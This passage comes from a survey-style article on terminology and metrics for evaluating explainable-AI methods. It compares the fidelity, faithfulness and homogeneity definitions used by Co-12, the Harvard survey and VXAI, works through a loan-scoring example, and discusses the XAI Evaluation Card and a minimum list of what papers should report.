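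The name "fidelity" has a different role in each scheme. In Co-12, it is a test of whether a surrogate's outputs match the model's, and counts towards completeness. In the Harvard survey, it is a synonym for faithfulness. In VXAI, it is one of seven properties, alongside "coverage". So even if every author followed one of these schemes, "our method has high fidelity" would be ambiguous unless the author named the scheme.

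In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) collected definitions from 29 papers and labelled each by its meaning, "independently of the name the authors had coined". They concluded that researchers often give similar properties different names because they measure them in different ways. For example, Carvalho and co-authors wrote of "representativeness" in tests without users and of "general and probable" explanations in tests with users, though both terms refer to how many cases the same causes can explain.

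Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues record whether each measure examines the process that generates an explanation or the explanation's abstract content, format or communication to the user. This helps to show when a measure does not work for a given type of explanation. For example, BLEU, a score for machine translations, can apply to explanations in sentences but not to heatmaps.

Their own definitions still clash with those of Co-12. They compare correctness and completeness to precision and recall. An explanation is correct if it names only causes that the model used, and complete if it names all of them. Co-12 describes the two properties similarly, as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth", but it also counts a surrogate's agreement with the model as evidence of completeness. The surrogate that uses overdrafts to imitate a model based on late payments could therefore be complete by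 the Co-12 test and have a recall of zero.

### Measuring homogeneity

Homogeneity means that some property of explanations has the same value for different groups. According to Subhash and colleagues, the existing formulas cover only faithfulness. They come from the 2022 paper by Aparna Balagopalan and co-authors, who first compute faithfulness separately for each group $g$:

$$F_g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_g|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_g}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),E(x)\big)$$

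Here $\mathcal{X}_g$ contains the inputs from group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}$ compares the surrogate's prediction $E(x)$ with the model's. If $F$ is the same average over all inputs and there are $G$ groups, the largest gap and the mean gap are

$$\Delta_{\max}=\max_g\,(F-F_g),\qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}|F_i-F_j|.$$

The bank's rule about late payments and income agrees with its model on 930 of 1,000 applications. Suppose it agrees on 760 of the 800 applicants under 60 and on 170 of the 200 older ones. Faithfulness is then 0.93 overall, 0.95 for the younger group and 0.85 for the older group. The largest gap is 0.93 − 0.85 = 0.08, and the mean gap is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. An older applicant is three times as likely as a younger one to get an explanation that contradicts the model.

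The largest gap depends on whether $\mathcal{L}$ measures agreement or error, and Subhash and colleagues allow both. The error is 0.07 overall, 0.05 for younger applicants and 0.15 for older ones. With error, the formula gives 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, which is the younger applicants' advantage rather than the older applicants' disadvantage. A bank could therefore report 0.02 using error or 0.08 using agreement for the same explanations, and cite the same definition. The mean gap does not have this problem because it uses absolute differences.

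Explanations can be poor even when the gap is small. A rule that was wrong for half the applicants in each group would have a gap of zero. Balagopalan and co-authors also found that reducing the gap can lower faithfulness overall, and suggested that maximising faithfulness for the worst-served group may be better.

The Harvard survey also describes homogeneity as low sensitivity of the explanation to group membership, which is a different requirement from equal faithfulness across groups. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the refusal score of anyone over 60. A faithful explanation has to mention age to a customer of 61 but not to one of 59. These explanations are equally faithful, so the faithfulness gap between the groups is zero, but they are sensitive to group membership. An explanation that hid the effect of age from both customers would be insensitive to group membership, but it would conceal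 the discrimination.

Co-12 also uses the word "homogeneity", but with a different meaning. Its "covariate homogeneity" test checks how consistently a feature in an explanation represents one concept that people understand, which has nothing to do with groups of people. Two schemes intended to organise the terminology have therefore added another word with two meanings.

### Inconsistencies within the Harvard survey

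Terms are hard to keep consistent even within a single paper. In the July 2024 version of the survey, Subhash and colleagues first call their four properties robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity, but in the conclusion they call them sensitivity, faithfulness, complexity and group-based differences. High sensitivity is the opposite of high robustness. The section headings pair most of the synonyms, so a careful reader can follow, but someone who searches the paper for one name will miss part of the discussion.

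A more serious problem is that the headings for faithfulness tests swap "necessity" and "sufficiency". This affects the second of the three subsections on attributions.

| Subsection | Tests that remove features | Tests that keep only some features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of features | necessity | sufficiency |
| Relative change in the output | sufficiency | necessity |
| Exact change in the output | necessity | sufficiency |

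The middle row is probably a mistake. In ordinary usage, a feature is necessary if the result fails without it, and removing the feature tests this. But a researcher who read only the middle subsection would get the labels backwards.

Another inconsistency is harder to avoid, because it concerns a measure that fits under two properties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks compute their output by multiplying each learned concept $h_i(x)$ by a coefficient $E_i(x)$ and adding up the results. The coefficients are the explanation, and they can differ from one input to the next. The measure of how much they vary is

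$$\big\|\nabla f(x)-E(x)^{\top}\nabla h(x)\big\|.$$

The first term is how fast the model's output changes near $x$, and the second is how fast it would change if the coefficients stayed fixed. In a model with a single concept, $h(x)=x$, a constant coefficient of 2 gives the output $2x$, so both terms are 2 and the measure is 0. If the coefficient is $x$ instead, the output is $x^2$. At $x=3$, the output changes at a rate of 6 but would change at a rate of 3 if the coefficient stayed fixed, so the measure is 3.

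Subhash and colleagues classify this measure under complexity, because a model with constant coefficients is linear and therefore simple. Two sections later, they write that it measures sensitivity to changes in the input. Both descriptions are right, since steady coefficients make the model simpler and its explanations more robust. A scheme that puts each measure in only one category has to leave out one of these facts.

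Co-12 avoids the problem by letting one test count towards several properties. Its version of the deletion test counts towards correctness, completeness and compactness, but a reader cannot tell from a better score which of the three has improved.

### What shared software fixes

Code defines a property more precisely than a heading does, because a program has to compute something definite. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, the Quantus library contained 27 measures in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and "axiomatic". OpenXAI, a benchmark by Chirag Agarwal and co-authors, had 11 measures under faithfulness and stability.

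A library supplies a measure's formula and default values for settings that papers often leave out. Two teams that use the same version and settings on the same model, data and attributions should get the same score, apart from differences caused by random draws. This is an improvement, because a review by Coroama and Groza, cited by Gipiškis and Kurasova, found no code for many proposed measures.

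However, a library also keeps whatever names its authors chose. One of these two uses "robustness" and the other "stability" for the same general property. The number of libraries adds to the difficulty. In 2023, Le and co-authors counted 86 measures across 17 toolkits.

A library can also attach an existing name to a new formula. The Quantus version of effective complexity, for example, counts only the scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it gives 2 for both the correct loan attribution and the reversed one, while the original formula gave 2 and 4. Everyone who runs the library will get the same 2, but a reader who knows the original definition will wrongly conclude that the reversed attribution is as good as the correct one.

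Shared defaults carry a similar risk. If hundreds of papers use a library's default baseline, their scores will be easier to compare, but the baseline may suit photographs better than loan files. Benchmarks with fixed data are narrower still. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say that Agarwal and co-authors' framework works only with particular explanation methods and with datasets made for the benchmark.

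### A form for documenting measures

Gipiškis and Kurasova try to improve what authors write about the names, without changing the names themselves. They propose the XAI Evaluation Card, a twelve-field form for any paper that introduces a new measure. It is modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe a model's performance and intended use. They completed one for the deletion curve.

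| Field | What authors enter | Entry for the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Name | a unique, descriptive name | deletion area under the curve |
| Target properties | each property, with a reference to its definition | "Faithfulness / Fidelity" |
| Grounding level | computation, user study or test with experts | computation |
| Evaluation context | type of model, data and explanation | attributions for images or text; the model must output probabilities or logits |
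| Assumptions | what must hold for the measure to work | the replacement values do not break the model |
| Implementation | whether code exists, and where | yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | tests of sensitivity and stability, correlation with other measures, cost | very sensitive to the replacement values; moderate to high cost |
| Gaming risk | how to score well without a better explanation | pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
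| Known failure cases | when the result misleads | highly correlated features |
| Relationship to other measures | agreements and disagreements | similar to comprehensiveness; may disagree with faithfulness correlation |
| Disagreement handling | which measure to prefer, and why | prefer it to the insertion curve when looking for features the model needs |
| Limitations | when not to use the measure | not on its own, because it may test how the model copes with missing data |

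The fields for gaming, failure cases and disagreement are the most useful, because authors rarely volunteer this information. For example, a reader would learn from the entry on correlated features about the problem with late payments and the overdraft in the model with four warning signs.

The completed example also leaves the old ambiguity in place. Authors are supposed to give a reference for the definition of each target property, but the entry "Faithfulness / Fidelity" has none. The entry on validation refers to "empirical studies" without naming them or giving a correlation with any other measure. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card offers no way to decide whether "faithfulness" in one paper corresponds to "fidelity" in another. Their own example joins the two terms with a slash, treating them as equivalent without explanation.

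The card is also limited because it describes a measure, not a particular use of it. The example allows several replacements for removed pixels, and a published score could be based on any of them. Most papers that report a deletion curve did not introduce that measure, so their authors would have no card to complete. The card would help more if every paper that reports a score attached a short version with its own settings, including whether a high value is good.

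Gipiškis and Kurasova expect authors to resist extra paperwork. They suggest adding the card to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, starting with workshops, and letting language models fill in factual fields such as the link to the code. Authors would still write the entries that require judgement, such as the gaming risk. Gipiškis and Kurasova think a requirement enforced by reviewers would work best, but so far these are only proposals.

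### Have other researchers adopted the terms?

Dembinsky and colleagues list 30 earlier reviews and the properties each one used, which gives a rough picture up to January 2025. Twelve of these reviews date from 2023 or later. Seven of the twelve sort measures under named properties, and only one, by Le and co-authors, uses Co-12. Dembinsky and colleagues did not adopt Co-12 either, keeping "consistency" and "continuity" but choosing other names for most of their remaining properties.

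The Quantus software library may have spread its vocabulary further. Bommer and co-authors used five of its six categories to evaluate explanations in climate science. The LATEC benchmark drew on Quantus code, and its three properties, faithfulness, robustness and complexity, are all among the six. But these three words were common before Quantus existed, so only the closer match in the climate study suggests that the library influenced the choice of terms.

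Recent papers show little sign of converging on shared terms. In 2026, Sanchez and Yu proposed a five-tier scheme with its own documentation form, the TRUST Card. They call faithfulness "descriptive accuracy", a term from a 2019 paper by James Murdoch and co-authors. They cite none of the three schemes, nor the XAI Evaluation Card, even though one of their tiers concerns shared language. Also in 2026, Conti and colleagues applied "stability" to repeated runs, which is not what the term means in OpenXAI.

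Even if few authors use Co-12's terms, the list can help readers match terms across papers. Nauta and colleagues explain correctness as the "descriptive accuracy" of an explanation and cite the same 2019 paper, so a reader who knows their list can connect the two terms.

The evidence suggests low adoption, but it is limited. One new scheme cannot represent the whole field, the list of reviews ends before VXAI appeared, and the XAI Evaluation Card is too recent to judge.

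Pressure from outside the field has not obviously helped. Dembinsky and colleagues note that an EU expert group, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US defence research agency DARPA have all identified explainability as a crucial part of trustworthy AI. That gives companies a reason to evaluate explanations but does not settle which formula they should report as faithfulness.

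### The least a paper should report

Shared names may be a long way off, so a paper should give enough information for readers to ignore the name. The proposals above, and the ways unstated settings can change a result, suggest a short list of what to report, illustrated here with the AOPC of the correct loan attribution, which is 0.13.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The formula and the claim it tests | average drop in the refusal score as features are removed; tests whether the ranking puts the most influential features first |
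| Direction and possible range | high is good; from 0.07 for the worst ranking to 0.13 for the best |
| Model, output and inputs | the bank's model; probability of non-repayment; one applicant |
| How features are removed | reset to the average applicant's values |
| How many are removed | zero to four, one at a time |
| How the attribution is processed | signed scores, largest first, no rescaling |
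| How results are combined | mean of five values; no random draws |
| Score of an uninformative explanation | 0.10, the average over random rankings |
| Code | library, version and any changed defaults |

The formula has to come first because a name and a citation can point to the wrong calculation. For example, the Harvard survey adds absolute-value bars to comprehensiveness, and Quantus changes effective complexity. Stating the claim lets readers judge whether the measure suits their purpose, which is the aim of the card's field for target properties.

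Readers can interpret a score if they know the range of possible scores and what an uninformative explanation would get. Here, 0.13 is the best possible score for this model and applicant, though it looks low on its own, and a random ranking would already get 0.10. Finding the exact range may take too much computation for long inputs, but testing random rankings takes little. A paper that uses random draws or many inputs should also report how much the scores vary, and one that makes a fairness claim should give the score for each group.

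Some differences between papers then become easy to correct. A paper that leaves out the step at which nothing has been removed reports this AOPC as 0.16 instead of 0.13, and a reader who knows both rules can convert one figure into the other. A reader can't convert between figures that use different baselines. If another paper replaced late payments with zero instead of the average, someone would have to run the test again, which would require the attributions and access to the model as well as the code.
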